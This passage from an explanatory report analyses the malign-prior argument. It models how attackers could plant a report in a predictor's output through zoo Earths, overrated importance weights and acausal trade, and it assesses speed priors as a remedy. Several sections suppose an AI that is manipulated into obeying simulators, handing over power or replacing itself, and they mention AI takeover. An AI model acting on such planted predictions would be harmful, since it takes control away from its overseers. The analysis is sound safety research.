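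Matolcsi gives a personal example of separating belief from action. While writing about simulations, Matolcsi thought it fairly likely that the simulation would end when the work was finished, perhaps with a message of thanks in the sky. But Matolcsi would have refused to bet $100 on seeing the message, because money is worthless in a simulation that is about to stop. The money could do some good in the real world, so it makes sense to bet as if one lived there, even while thinking it unlikely.

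Changing the agent's decision rule to causal decision theory would not make it safe, even though it would then ignore any bargain with beings in other universes. A commenter under Wyeth's post points out that if such an agent believes that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations whose owners reward obedience, it will obey, because obeying causes the reward. Wyeth answers that experience should correct the belief when the reward fails to arrive. The commenter objects that by then the agent may have done something irreversible, such as handing over all its power. Wyeth also notes that threats can stay credible for longer than promises, because an agent that always obeys never finds out whether a threat was real.

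Another suggestion, from a commenter on Matolcsi's post, is to give the oracle the goal of accurately answering its makers in the base universe, so that its accuracy in simulations doesn't count toward that goal. This would deal with the simulated oracles in the story, but not with zoo Earths, whose inhabitants are also in the base universe and also built their own predictor.

The people outside the room can't make the correction after the prediction comes out, because they see only a list of possible reports and their probabilities. The planted report has nearly all the probability. The report that would arrive on the natural Earth has about one part in a million, as may many other strings that wrong hypotheses predict. The people can't tell from the list which string goes with which planet. The predictor would have to account for the stakes by giving each copy of itself an importance weight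 before it adds the copies together.

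## Weighting predictors by importance, and why a small error defeats it

A naturalized inductor that counts its own copies can predict whatever the builders of the most copies want it to predict. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor considers instead weighting each copy by how much of the universe its decision affects. The copy on the natural Earth would then count for more than a copy on one of the aliens' zoo Earths, where people control only what the aliens give them.

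Only the last step of the prediction changes. Instead of counting every copy once, the inductor gives each one an *importance weight* equal to the influence of its decision, and the probability of a report is

total weight of the copies that receive it / total weight of all the copies.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the natural Earth's decision controls 10^20 units of value. The aliens have again built a million zoo Earths, and the decision on each one controls 10^10 units. Together the zoo Earths have a weight of only 10^16, so the natural copy's share rises from about one in a million to

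10^20 / (10^20 + 10^16) = 99.99%.

If the people outside the sealed room draw a report at random according to the predicted probabilities, they now get the planted report about once in 10,000 draws.

The weights work because the aliens can gain influence only by giving influence to people on zoo Earths. The number of zoo Earths no longer matters, since a million that control 10^10 units each count together for exactly as much as one that controls 10^16. To give the planted report even odds, the aliens would have to let people on zoo Earths decide what happens to 10^20 units, which is as much as the aliens hope to win.

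Matolcsi draws the same principle from the story of the oracle and the alien treaty. People who care about how much good they do should multiply the probability that a decision turns out well by the stakes, which are usually far higher in base reality than in a simulation that takes little compute to run.

Matolcsi notes some exceptions. A civilisation with a huge universe might run a very large simulation, or the simulators might reward simulated people with resources outside the simulation. A decision in such a simulation could matter more than one in a base reality where people can reach very little. Matolcsi still thinks it reasonable, as a first approximation, to treat base realities as far more important, because the huge universe outside the simulation matters even more than the simulation does.

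### Giving zoo Earths something worthless

The inductor needs a rule, which Taylor calls an importance metric, for calculating how much of the universe a decision affects. Counting cubic light years would be simple but probably wrong. Taylor's example is that some regions may be more habitable for humans than others, in which case a predictor near the more habitable ones should get more weight. The designers must therefore know which parts of the universe are important before the inductor has predicted anything.

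If the metric rates a region too highly, the aliens can find that region and give zoo Earths access to it. They give up little, because the region isn't worth much, but the zoo predictors gain as much weight as if their decisions controlled something valuable.

Suppose the metric overrates one region by a factor of 10^5. The region might have many stars and planets that are useless because of some local condition the designers didn't know about. The aliens then give the zoo Earths resources only from this region. Each zoo Earth still controls resources with a true value of 10^10, but the metric rates them at 10^15, so a million zoo Earths have a total weight of 10^21.

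| How the inductor weights its copies | Natural copy's weight | Weight of a million zoo copies | Natural copy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy counts once | 1 | 10^6 | 0.0001% |
| Correct importance weights | 10^20 | 10^16 | 99.99% |
| The zoos' region overrated by 10^5 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 9.1% |

The aliens give up the same 10^16 units whether the weights are right or wrong. With correct weights, this gives them about a one in 10,000 chance of controlling the natural Earth's 10^20 units. That chance is worth slightly less than 10^16 units on average, so they lose by trying. With the overrated region, they get a 91% chance, which is worth about 9,000 times what they give up. If the metric highly rated a completely worthless region, they would give up nothing by using it.

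Only relative errors matter. A metric that doubled the value of everything would leave every share unchanged. Halving the value of the natural Earth's region while valuing the aliens' region correctly would help the aliens exactly as much as doubling the value of theirs.

### How small an error is enough?

A careful designer might avoid an error of 10^5, and Taylor doesn't say how accurate the metric has to be. The simple model below is original to this report.

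Let V be the true value of everything that the natural copy's decision controls. A single group of attackers gives zoo Earths resources with a true value of c. The metric rates V correctly but rates the attackers' resources at k times their true value, so k = 1 means that there is no error. The planted report then has a probability of

kc / (kc + V).

The model assumes that people on the natural Earth act on the planted report with this probability, and that they then use all of V as the attackers want. It also assumes that the attackers care only about the expected amount they control, and that a unit of value is worth the same to them wherever it is. Their expected profit is

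V × kc / (kc + V) − c.

With correct weights, the attackers win V × c / (c + V) on average. Because V / (c + V) is less than one, this is always less than the c they spend. If V is 100 and the attackers spend 10, they get a 9.1% chance of controlling 100 units, so they win 9.1 on average.

If k is 2, the same 10 units count as 20. The planted report now has a probability of 20/120, or 16.7%, so the attackers have used 10 units to get something worth 16.7. When the attack is very small compared with V, they gain almost k units for each unit they use. So whenever k is even slightly greater than 1, some attack gains more than it uses.

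Each further unit brings back less, because it adds less to a share that is already larger. The attackers should stop when the last unit they spend brings back exactly one unit. Taking the derivative of their winnings with respect to c, this happens when

k × V² / (kc + V)² = 1, or kc + V = V√k.

Under the best attack, the natural copy's share, V / (kc + V), equals 1/√k, so the attack captures the remaining 1 − 1/√k.

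| Error in the metric (k) | Attackers spend, as a share of V | Probability of the planted report | Expected profit, as a share of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 4.4% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 9% | 90% | 81% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Beyond k = 4, larger errors reduce the share of V that the attackers must use and make success more likely. At k = 100, they use 9% of V for a 90% chance of controlling all of it.

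An error of 10% gives the planted report about a one in twenty chance. Whether this defeats the proposal depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two crops might accept the risk, but people deciding the future of a large part of the universe probably shouldn't. The risk also accumulates, so people who make fifteen such decisions and face a new attack each time will more likely than not act on at least one planted report.

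The gain at k = 1.1 is small, and building planets and hiding machines on them could use it up if little is at stake. A small error might therefore protect a minor decision and still leave a major one worth attacking. In the earlier example, V was 10^20, and 0.2% of that is more than twenty million times what one zoo Earth controls.

### The attackers choose the region

A metric that is accurate on average may still be very inaccurate in some regions, and k measures the error in the region that the attackers pick. They can search for the worst one because they already need a copy of the inductor's program to build zoo predictors, and that program contains the metric. They only have to compare the metric's rating of each region with how much they would lose by giving that region up, so they don't need to know what people on the natural Earth really value.

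Suppose the metric is as likely to rate a region too high as too low, and its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the typical error is a factor of 2, about two-thirds of the ratings lie between half and double the true value. The worst error the attackers find then depends on how many regions they can search.

| Typical error | Worst of 1,000 regions | Share captured there | Worst of a million regions | Share captured there |
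|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.36 times | 14% | 1.59 times | 21% |
| A factor of 2 | 9.5 times | 67% | 29 times | 81% |

With a million regions to choose from, a metric usually within 10% of the truth can give the planted report a probability of 21%. A metric usually within a factor of 2 gives it 81%, even though it would have rated the attackers' region fairly if that region had been drawn at random. These figures assume that the worst region is large enough for the best attack. If it is too small, the attackers can use it up and move on to the next worst, which lowers their share somewhat.

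They might also create new errors. If the metric measures habitability by counting rocky planets at a suitable distance from a star, aliens who can build zoo Earths could also build vast numbers of useless bare rocks that pass the test. The designers could add a test for water, and then for air, but each new test gives the aliens something new to imitate. Taylor mentions "other resources" besides parts of space, and a metric could just as easily overrate energy or computer time.

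### Other attackers and other ways of choosing

If several groups of attackers compete, each one ignores the influence it takes from the others, so together they spend more than a single group would. New groups have a reason to join as long as a unit spent brings back more than one unit. They stop when

kV / (kC + V) = 1,

where C is what all the groups spend together. The natural copy's share is then 1/k instead of 1/√k. At k = 4, this reduces it from 50% to 25%, and at k = 100 from 10% to 1%. The attackers as a whole spend exactly what they win, so competition ruins their profits and makes things worse for everybody else. Correct weights still protect the natural copy in this case, because with k = 1 nobody has a reason to start.

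The people outside the room could always act on the most probable report instead of drawing one at random. If the inductor is certain what the natural Earth's report will be, the attackers then gain complete control once kc slightly exceeds V, which means spending a little over V/k. An attack is therefore still worthwhile at any k above 1. At k = 1.1, the attackers spend about 91% of V for complete control, whereas drawing at random would have limited them to a probability of 5%.

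The rule is more dangerous because a year's thought is hard to predict word for word. Suppose the inductor divides the natural copy's weight equally between 1,000 possible reports, so that each has at most V/1,000. Attackers who put all their weight on a single text can then make it the most probable report with slightly more than V/1,000, even if the weights are correct. Drawing a report at random avoids this weakness because the natural reports' combined weight then counts.

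The attackers may be averse to risk. Since an attack brings a certain loss and only a chance of gain, they would then need a larger error to find it worthwhile. Risk would matter less to those who attacked many civilisations at once, because their gains would average out. A planted report might also fail to persuade its readers. If it works only half the time, the attackers can expect half the gain, and an attack is worthwhile only if k is greater than 2.

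A more serious weakness in the model is that it treats c as gone for good. People on the zoo Earths run the same inductor on the same data, and they are just as likely to act on the planted report. If that report tells them to give everything to the attackers, the attackers lose c only when people draw the real report. Their expected profit becomes

V × (k − 1)c / (kc + V).

With correct weights, the attackers' profit is zero however much they stake, so attacking is a fair bet, where before it was a losing one. With any k above 1, the profit keeps growing as they stake more, so they no longer have a reason to stop. At k = 1.1, attackers who own ten times V and stake all of it give the planted report a probability of 92%.

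One could try to prevent this by having the importance metric count only what people on a zoo Earth would end up controlling after acting on the prediction. But the inductor would then have to compute what those people will do with its prediction before making it.

### When the attackers want our resources more than their own

All of this assumes that the attackers value a unit of the natural Earth's resources exactly as much as a unit of their own. Suppose instead that they value it v times as much. Returning to the original model, in which the attackers don't get c back, their expected profit is now

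v × V × kc / (kc + V) − c,

and the best attack captures 1 − 1/√(kv). The product kv has replaced k. If the metric is perfect but the attackers want the natural Earth's resources four times as much as their own, they capture half of the probability.

The number v can also be less than 1, because aliens might care less about distant places or doubt that the natural Earth exists. If v is 1/10, errors of up to a factor of ten do no harm. Aliens who care only about what their actions cause, and who can't physically affect the natural Earth, have a v of zero and no reason to attack. So designers could tolerate an imperfect metric if they knew that every likely attacker had a low v, but they would need to know what unknown civilisations want.

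Taylor compares the problem of the overrated region to *acausal trade*. The Alignment Forum reference article *Acausal trade* describes this as a trade in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. They may be unable to communicate or affect each other, and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. Each cooperates because the other can predict whether it will. An agent gains nothing by planning to back out at the last moment, because a good enough predictor will foresee this and won't cooperate either.

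The article gives a toy example with two kinds of agent, one that mainly values time and one that mainly values space. The first can't do much for its own goals in a universe with plenty of space and little time. It may do better to run the second agent's program there, provided that the second would run the first's program in a universe with plenty of time. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* similarly suggests that civilisations that will never meet should help others when they can serve those others' values more efficiently than their own.

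Each agent in the example has to know what it values. If the first one wrongly believed that it valued space, it would trade time for space and end up worse off. Taylor similarly argues that trading with aliens can be a bad idea for an agent that doesn't know in advance which parts of space and which other resources it values.

An importance-weighted inductor makes such a trade without anyone deciding to. The weights in its program fix how much influence over the prediction the aliens get for each resource they give to a zoo Earth. The aliens can read these terms, and nobody on the natural Earth can renegotiate them. In the model, k is the size of the error in the value the weights assign to what the aliens offer, and v is how much the aliens want the influence they get in return.

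### A fair deal, and for whom

If the importance weights are right, it isn't obvious that anyone should object to the simulators' influence. In the comments under the 2024 post, Matolcsi argues that simulators can't exploit expected values the way they can exploit probabilities. Someone who cares about expected value can ignore a copy of themselves in a tiny simulation. If the simulators offer a large simulation, or rewards in the outside world, Matolcsi calls that "not hacking your decision making, but a fair deal".

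We can test this in the model by adding up what people control on the natural Earth and the zoo Earths. Before the attack, they control V. Afterwards, they control c plus the part of V that the attackers haven't captured. In all three cases below, kv is 4, so the attackers capture half of V.

| Error (k) | Attackers' preference (v) | Kept on the natural Earth | Gained on zoo Earths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
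| 1 | 4 | 50% of V | 100% of V | 150% of V |
| 2 | 2 | 50% of V | 50% of V | 100% of V |
| 4 | 1 | 50% of V | 25% of V | 75% of V |

With correct weights, the attackers give up V to get half of V, and both sides gain by their own standards. With a fourfold error and no difference in values, they give up a quarter of V for the same half. In general, people as a whole gain when v, the attackers' preference for the natural Earth's resources, is greater than k, the metric's error.

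Matolcsi is therefore right about the first case, as long as people on the natural Earth care as much about what happens on zoo Earths as about their own future, and people on the zoo Earths keep what they receive. Someone who cares only about the natural Earth has lost half of everything. If people on the zoo Earths give their resources back because of the planted report, the aliens have given up much less than the table suggests.

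*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, another post by Matolcsi from 2024, proposes a similar trade in which humans are the buyers. The trade is meant to protect people in worlds where an AI with other goals takes over. In worlds where people keep control and come to own a large part of the universe, they would run many simulations of societies about to build such an AI, or if necessary use real planets monitored by tiny robots. Any AI that took over one of these societies but left its humans unharmed would receive ten planets in the real universe.

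An AI that can't tell whether it is in base reality or a simulation is offered a deal in which it gives up Earth if it is in base reality and gains ten planets if it is in a simulation. If it values all planets equally, it should accept if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is greater than one in eleven.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had argued against schemes of this kind. One of his objections, as Matolcsi reports it, was that people can't get an AI to give up half the universe by offering its simulated copies less than half. Matolcsi agrees. This resembles the case in which k and v are both 1, where the side making the offer always gives up more than it gains. The ten-planet offer avoids the problem because many people would gladly give up ten distant planets to save everyone on Earth, so their v is more than 10. Matolcsi concedes that the deal is bad for a total utilitarian,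 who would add up the value of all the planets and count a net loss of nine.

Soares also doubted that the people proposing the trade would have enough to offer. He calculated that if people are 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from keeping control, the worlds where they succeed carry so little weight that they would struggle to secure a single star for the others, even by trading all the matter they own. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad. Attackers in an unlikely universe would face the same limit, because an inductor that weighs possible worlds by their probability has to discount whatever they offer. This leaves them with less to offer, but k still only has to exceed 1 before they can gain from offering it. The discount would not apply to aliens in our own universe.

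Another commenter under Matolcsi's 2024 post on the Solomonoff prior questions whether a correct exchange rate exists. Calculating the impact of a decision requires a prior over worlds, and the commenter thinks people choose this prior much as they choose their ethics, with some choices more natural than others. Beings who had chosen different priors could then bargain. On this view, v could differ from 1 even between civilisations that wanted the same things, because they disagreed about which worlds count for more. Matolcsi finds it plausible that there is an objective measure of how real each world is, and that people might be able to discover it.

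Taylor's worry applies either way, since the designers have to put some values into the inductor before they can use it to learn about the universe. Taylor was pessimistic about anyone getting the importance metric right at that stage, and reported that Christiano was too.

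## Where correct importance weights could come from

To write an importance metric, designers have to know which parts of the universe matter. That depends on where the habitable planets are and what people could do with them, which are the kind of questions designers would ask a predictor. But they can't trust the predictor's answers until the metric is right. Taylor thought this circularity would make the metric very hard to get right (*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*).

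Trying to break the circle by working in stages would leave the first stage open to attack. Suppose the designers first ran the predictor without importance weights, asked it only about astronomy, and used its answers to write the metric. Those answers would then matter as much as every later decision that relies on the metric. Aliens who wanted to plant a report from the sealed room could first make the predictor describe a barren region as full of good planets. That one false answer would give them the overrated region they need. People could check the answers with telescopes, but only for regions their telescopes reach, where they have little need for a predictor.

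The attackers don't have this problem. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes Christiano's 2016 description of their strategy, in which they search for places where someone is using the universal prior to make important decisions and weight those places "by something like their importance to us", where "us" means the attackers. They already know what they want and can study their universe for as long as they like before acting, whereas the designers have to fix their weights at the start.

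### Goals instead of weights

A commenter on Taylor's post argues that nobody needs to write an importance metric by hand, and that it is enough to build an agent that chooses actions for their consequences and has the correct *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is.

Suppose such an agent thinks it is a million times more likely to be on a zoo Earth than on the natural Earth. It receives an order to hand over everything its people control. On the natural Earth, obeying would lose 10^20 units of value. On a zoo Earth, the aliens will take away 10^10 units if it refuses. Weighted by the odds, the loss from refusing is a million times 10^10, or 10^16, which is a ten-thousandth of the loss from obeying, so the agent refuses. It still believes it is almost certainly in a zoo, but it acts as if it were on the natural Earth because so much more depends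 on its choice there.

This approach also removes part of the circularity. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including any local condition that makes a region useless, and the agent applies its utility function to that universe. The designers therefore only have to specify what would make a region valuable, without finding out in advance which regions are habitable.

That is still a lot to specify, and the commenter admits that the argument moves the problem instead of solving it. The commenter thinks designers might get the utility function from *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a learner watches a teacher and infers the goals that would explain the teacher's behaviour. The commenter adds, "However, then we fall into the trap again." If aliens can corrupt the learner's predictions about the teacher, they can also corrupt the goals it infers.

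Predictions matter here because past behaviour fits many different goals. A teacher who has spent ten years saving money may be planning to build a hospital or a palace. To tell which, the learner has to predict what the teacher will do later, or would do in other circumstances. A malign hypothesis can match all ten years of behaviour and then predict that the teacher will happily give everything to the aliens. A learner that believes this will conclude that the teacher was saving the money for the aliens.

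Suppose hypotheses of this kind hold 90% of the weight and the intended hypothesis holds 10%. Handing over the natural Earth's resources loses 10^20 units under the teacher's real goals but gains 10^20 under the planted ones. The agent expects a net gain of 8 × 10^19 units, so it hands over the resources. The high stakes on the natural Earth, which protected the agent in the first example, now give it a reason to obey. A commenter on Taylor's post agrees that learning the goals from a teacher only moves the problem to another level.

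The designers could avoid the trap by writing the utility function themselves. They would then need a definition of value that gives sensible answers in any universe a hypothesis might describe, and attackers could search it for mistakes just as they would search an importance metric.

### How many bits does importance take?

The prior might already contain the importance weights. Cohen's direct program searches for strings that people use in important decisions and prints one of them, so it has to describe importance somehow. If that program were short enough to outweigh the programs containing malign agents, the predictor wouldn't need a separate importance metric.

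In a 2018 discussion of Mikulik's version of the argument, Christiano asked a commenter how many bits it would take to specify that the predictions people make about a string using the universal prior are very important. He thought that defining the prior explicitly would take too many bits, because the program would have to describe the reference machine, and that the program would do better to refer to whichever prior the people in the simulated world use.

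Referring to the prior in this way avoids having to describe it but brings in people who use other machines. Xu guesses that narrowing the search to our machine would take another 20 to 30 bits, which is most or all of the 30 bits Cohen allowed for the whole direct program.

The malign agents need neither the description nor the extra bits, because their anthropic update already covers the choice of machine. It does take some bits to find agents who care about the right decisions, but the direct program also has to define which decisions matter, so this requirement makes both programs longer.

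The commenter defended the opposite view, that strings are simple for the same reason that they are useful. If many people benefit from predicting a string, there should be a simple underlying reason, and that reason should provide a way to compute the string without simulating any agents. A process that takes many bits to specify occurs rarely, so predicting it is seldom useful. For example, many civilisations would want to predict planetary orbits because gravity acts everywhere, and a short program for gravity can predict them.

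Christiano's counterexample was the camera, whose importance doesn't make it easier to locate. The report from the sealed room is more like the camera than the orbits, because it matters enormously to one group of people on one occasion and no general law specifies it. The commenter's argument works for strings that are useful to many people, but the attackers need only one string on which a few people are about to stake a great deal.

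Still, Christiano acknowledged that describing importance might take fewer bits than describing the agents, and agreed that the whole question depends on these constants.

Even if a direct program won, its weights might be wrong, because the prior favours short definitions of importance, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a program that measures importance by the energy people control takes 40 bits, and one that measures it by what people really value takes 100. The cruder program starts with 2^60 times as much weight. If it makes our string a thousand times less probable than the better program does, it loses about 10 bits of that lead and still has about 2^50 times as much weight when people ask for the report.

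People on zoo Earths also use predictors to make decisions, so the cruder program includes them in its search. Aliens could give those people a region with plenty of energy and nothing else of value. The program would then print the planted report with high probability, even though it contains no agents who chose to attack its output.

### Learning what the teacher wants soon

The commenter who pointed out the trap in learning from a teacher also suggested a way to act while the intended and malign hypotheses both have substantial weight. The learner would infer only the teacher's *instrumental goals*, the things the teacher wants because they will be useful later. To do this, it would concentrate on times when the hypotheses agree about what the teacher will do.

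In an invented case, the teacher's next few years might look like this.

| Period | Intended hypothesis | Malign hypothesis | Effect on the inferred goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | The teacher saves money, stays healthy and keeps control of the AI | The same | Full |
| Year 4 onwards | The teacher builds hospitals | The teacher gives everything to the aliens | Almost none |

Inverse reinforcement learning normally includes a discount function, which sets how much each future time counts. The commenter proposes choosing that function so that times of high uncertainty count for very little. The learner then looks for goals that explain just the first three years. It concludes that the teacher wants to reach the end of year 3 with money, good health and control of the AI. It can help with these without knowing what the teacher will do in year 4.

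The method needs some periods when the hypotheses agree, and the commenter argues that the malign hypotheses can't prevent these periods. The malign hypotheses lose weight whenever the learner observes the teacher while the hypotheses disagree. Suppose the intended hypothesis is deterministic and 100 bits long. If malign hypotheses with half of the total weight predict something false about the teacher every day, each day adds one bit to the predictor's log loss, so this can happen at most 100 times. If only a tenth of the weight is on the false prediction, it can happen about 650 times. Attackers would presumably save their weight for a later date, and the commenter expects them to choose one late enough that people can't defend themselves just by watching for a long time first.

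The intended hypothesis needs enough weight for the disagreement to be noticeable. If it has only a millionth of the weight, the learner will be almost certain that the teacher gives everything to the aliens in year 4, so it will treat year 4 as a time of high certainty and include it in full. The proposal therefore depends on an earlier repair, such as giving hypotheses a short way to refer to the predictor's source code.

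Even when the method works, it doesn't produce importance weights. Whether one region of space is worth giving up for another depends on what the teacher would do with each in the distant future, which the learner has deliberately ignored. An agent that has learned only to protect the teacher's resources can avoid trading with aliens, but it can't work out fair terms for a trade. It also can't supply the report from the sealed room, because the hypotheses disagree about the report's contents.

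A learner that knows only about years 1 to 3 might also mistake means for ends. It might conclude that the teacher values savings for their own sake, and resist when the teacher starts spending them in year 4. Repeating the process would help, because the first real hospital would count heavily against the malign hypothesis and the learner could then look further ahead. But some choices in the first three years can't be undone, and the right choice may depend on goals that the learner hasn't inferred yet.

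A reply to Taylor's post calls this a decent approach for people content to learn only instrumental goals and who use a bootstrapping procedure, in which each system helps build a better one. It also compares the method to learners that decline to answer when uncertain.

### Could any fixed prior be safe?

A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* argued in 2025 that malign hypotheses exploit an error in the prior, and that the universal prior is only one example of a prior with such an error. If the prior gave every universe the correct weight, agents who simulated a predictor and rewarded it for obeying would be offering a fair trade. But if it gives too much weight to universes a few bits simpler than ours, agents in those universes can persuade the predictor to give up its whole universe for a small share of theirs.

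A prior that overrated complicated universes would be wrong in the opposite direction, and different agents would benefit. The commenter concludes that any prior wrong by a few orders of magnitude is open to attack, and that "even tons of observations" won't correct it, because a good simulation produces the same observations as the real world. In the model from the last section, overrating the attackers' universe by just three bits would make k equal to 8, which gives the planted report a probability of about 65%.

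Wyeth again answers that a broken promise would correct the mistake, and the commenter objects that this may be too late. In an extreme example from Filan's interview with Kosoy, the simulators make the AI expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a different AI, and something horrible if it doesn't. By the time the wonderful thing fails to happen, the AI that could have learned from the mistake no longer exists.

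Experience also does less to correct the prior of an agent that chooses its own actions, such as AIXI with a dogmatic prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* mentions extra exploration and optimism as remedies. An optimistic agent judges its actions by the most favourable hypothesis it still considers possible, so threats would have less effect on it, but it would presumably be even easier to manipulate with promises.

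Wyeth agrees that other priors could have the problem, but expects most attacks on them to face the same obstacles as Adversaria's attack on the universal prior. The commenter doesn't find this very reassuring, replying that most of these obstacles reduce to whether the attackers' computing power, multiplied by the probability of their universe, is similar to ours. The rest require only that some attackers are willing to trade with beings they can't affect and have a better prior than we do.

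Wyeth also answers that someone who worries that most priors give simulations too much weight presumably has a prior that doesn't, so it must be possible to avoid that error. This is a good reply when designers know the direction of the error. If they thought that a prior overrated simulations by 20 bits, they could penalise every simulation hypothesis by 20 bits. They couldn't correct errors they hadn't noticed, and attackers would look for those. Penalising simulations would also do nothing about zoo Earths, which are real planets.

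The commenter partly conceded, having lost sight of Wyeth's question, which was whether the attack would happen in practice. They still thought that an ideal Bayesian reasoner with an imperfect prior and utility function that it could never change would be easy to exploit, even if it knew what the attackers were doing. But they didn't expect real AI systems to be like that. They expected the first superintelligent systems to use rough common sense, as people do, and to ignore such offers for the same reasons. Later systems might adopt a formal theory of reasoning, but only after considering malign priors and every other puzzle that humans could think of.

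Kosoy told Filan about a similar possibility, in which an agent with a cartesian prior discovers physicalist reasoning as one of its hypotheses. This could happen if the agent has access to a computer that can run a short version of the agent's source code. Kosoy was still unsure how it would work, and thought there would be advantages to starting with physicalism.

An agent that changes how it reasons still has to judge the new method by its current beliefs. If malign hypotheses already control those beliefs, they can influence which replacement it chooses, much as they could corrupt a survey of habitable planets. The commenter hopes common sense will prevent this. People generally refuse to give their savings to hypothetical simulators, but the commenter doesn't explain which part of human reasoning makes them refuse. Designers would need to know that before relying on it.

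## Penalising computation, and what follows for trained networks

The universal prior doesn't penalise a program for its running time, although simulating another world seems a wasteful way to predict what one person in a sealed room will write. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Taylor considers penalising hypotheses for running time, in the hope that the predictor would then just model the person, without anyone having to work out importance weights first. Taylor's intuition is that ideal weights would lead back to ordinary predictions anyway, so predicting people well shouldn't require thinking about aliens.

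### One bit for each doubling

A *speed prior* penalises a program's running time as well as its length. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed the first one, objecting that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a simpler version:

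S(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) / (running time of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

The running time is the number of steps p takes to print x. Doubling it halves the program's weight, just as an extra bit of length does, so a program's total penalty in bits is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time.

In the invented example from earlier sections, the agents' program has 240 bits and the intended one has 250, so the agents are ahead by 1,024 to 1. Suppose the agents' program also takes 2^60 (about 10^18) times as many steps as the intended one. It then loses 60 bits relative to the intended program, which is now ahead by 2^50 (about 10^15) to 1.

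*The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes Schmidhuber's own version, which uses coin tosses. A machine starts with a small allowance of steps. Whenever it exceeds the allowance, it tosses a coin. Heads doubles the allowance, and tails stops the machine. A program that needs 2^60 steps therefore needs about 60 heads to finish. The machine also tosses a coin to choose each bit of its program, and halves the allowance each time. Each bit of length therefore counts twice, once for the toss that chose it and once for the toss that restores the allowance. In the example, the agents' 10-bit advantage in length now counts as 20 bits, and the intended program is favoured by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion to one.

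Filan and colleagues show that their version can still learn. Suppose the data come from a 100-bit program that takes n³ steps to print n bits. The predictor's total log loss is then at most 100 + 3 × log2(n), which is about 190 bits for a record of a billion bits. For Solomonoff induction the bound would stay at 100 bits. Here it rises by three bits each time the record doubles in length, so it always leaves room for attackers to cause more loss. For partly random data, Filan and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their own version and leave the question open for Schmidhuber's. The difficulty with Schmidhuber's version is that it penalises a program's random bits twice, because they also count towards the program's length.

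Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors are computable to any desired accuracy. In the worst case, Filan and colleagues' method for computing Schmidhuber's version takes time exponential in the length of the data, and their method for computing their own takes doubly exponential time. They also prove that neither prior is computable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. Their argument resembles Putnam's. Any polynomial-time predictor can be used to build a sequence that is computable in polynomial time and that the predictor always gets wrong. Both speed priors learn such sequences, so neither can be computed in polynomial time.

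A computable prior helps the designers, because a naturalized inductor needs source code to look for. But it also helps the attackers, because they can run it. One objection to Christiano's argument, that agents inside a program can't compute the universal prior, therefore doesn't apply.

### A gentle penalty

A logarithmic penalty on computation is mild. A program that takes 2^1,000 steps loses only 1,000 bits, the storage needed for 125 letters of plain text. A program that modelled only the sealed room would save the time it takes to run the rest of the universe, but it would have to contain a description of the person inside, including their memories and knowledge. That description would surely take more than 125 letters. So even with this penalty, a program that runs an entire universe from simple beginnings could easily outweigh one that models only the room.

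The penalty might still favour our universe over the aliens'. If the aliens reproduce our history step by step inside their own much larger world, their program has to do everything the intended program does and much more. For this reason, Taylor suggests that a speed prior would penalise the zoo Earth hypothesis for its large surrounding context. But the natural Earth also has a large surrounding context, and a program that starts from the beginning of the universe has to compute all of it.

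Our physics may also be the slower of the two to simulate. The known general methods for simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer take time exponential in the number of particles, so the penalty in bits grows in proportion to that number. In a world like the Game of Life, each cell needs only a few steps per tick. If aliens in such a world could reproduce our sensor's record with fast approximations, the penalty would be larger for the intended hypothesis than for theirs. Christiano conceded that some real data might not allow such shortcuts, and nobody knows whether our data do.

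### Reasoning about aliens without simulating them

Taylor doesn't expect the speed prior to work, for a different reason. The prior penalises a program for the steps it takes, and that number needn't depend on the size of the world the program describes. A malign hypothesis could contain the laws of physics and a way to estimate their consequences without computing them in full, such as something like a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. Such a program could infer that aliens have probably built many zoo Earths and that our data probably come from one of them. People can follow this reasoning in a few minutes without simulating any aliens, and a program that did the same could be both short and fast.

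A commenter didn't see how this would work, since the reasoner would apparently still have to simulate the aliens to find out which bits they send. The commenter also didn't see how an Earth that aliens control could outweigh one they don't, unless each possible zoo Earth has about as much weight as the real one and they outnumber it.

The first point somewhat limits the attack. Suppose the reasoner is 99% sure that the report will be a planted one, but can only narrow the text down to a million equally likely possibilities. Each of these gets a probability of about one in a million. People who act on the most probable report may well get the real one, if the intended hypothesis has most of the remaining 1% and predicts what the person will say with fairly high confidence. If they draw a report at random instead, they will nearly always get one of the reasoner's guesses, which might not persuade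 anybody.

But the reasoner may be able to narrow the possibilities to far fewer than a million. Aliens who expect to face a reasoner like this have a reason to send something easy to guess, such as whichever message would work best on the readers. Finding that message requires a model of the readers, but a program that predicts a person for a year already needs a model of a human being. Testing a thousand messages on a model takes about a thousand times as long as running it once, which adds only about 10 bits under a logarithmic penalty.

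The commenter is therefore right that the reasoner has to work out the bits, but the speed prior doesn't penalise this heavily. A naturalized inductor with a speed prior would combine two repairs. Taylor couldn't say how hypotheses based on abstract reasoning would fit into it, but thought "it would be pretty weird if this combination solved the problem".

### A limit that rules out our own universe

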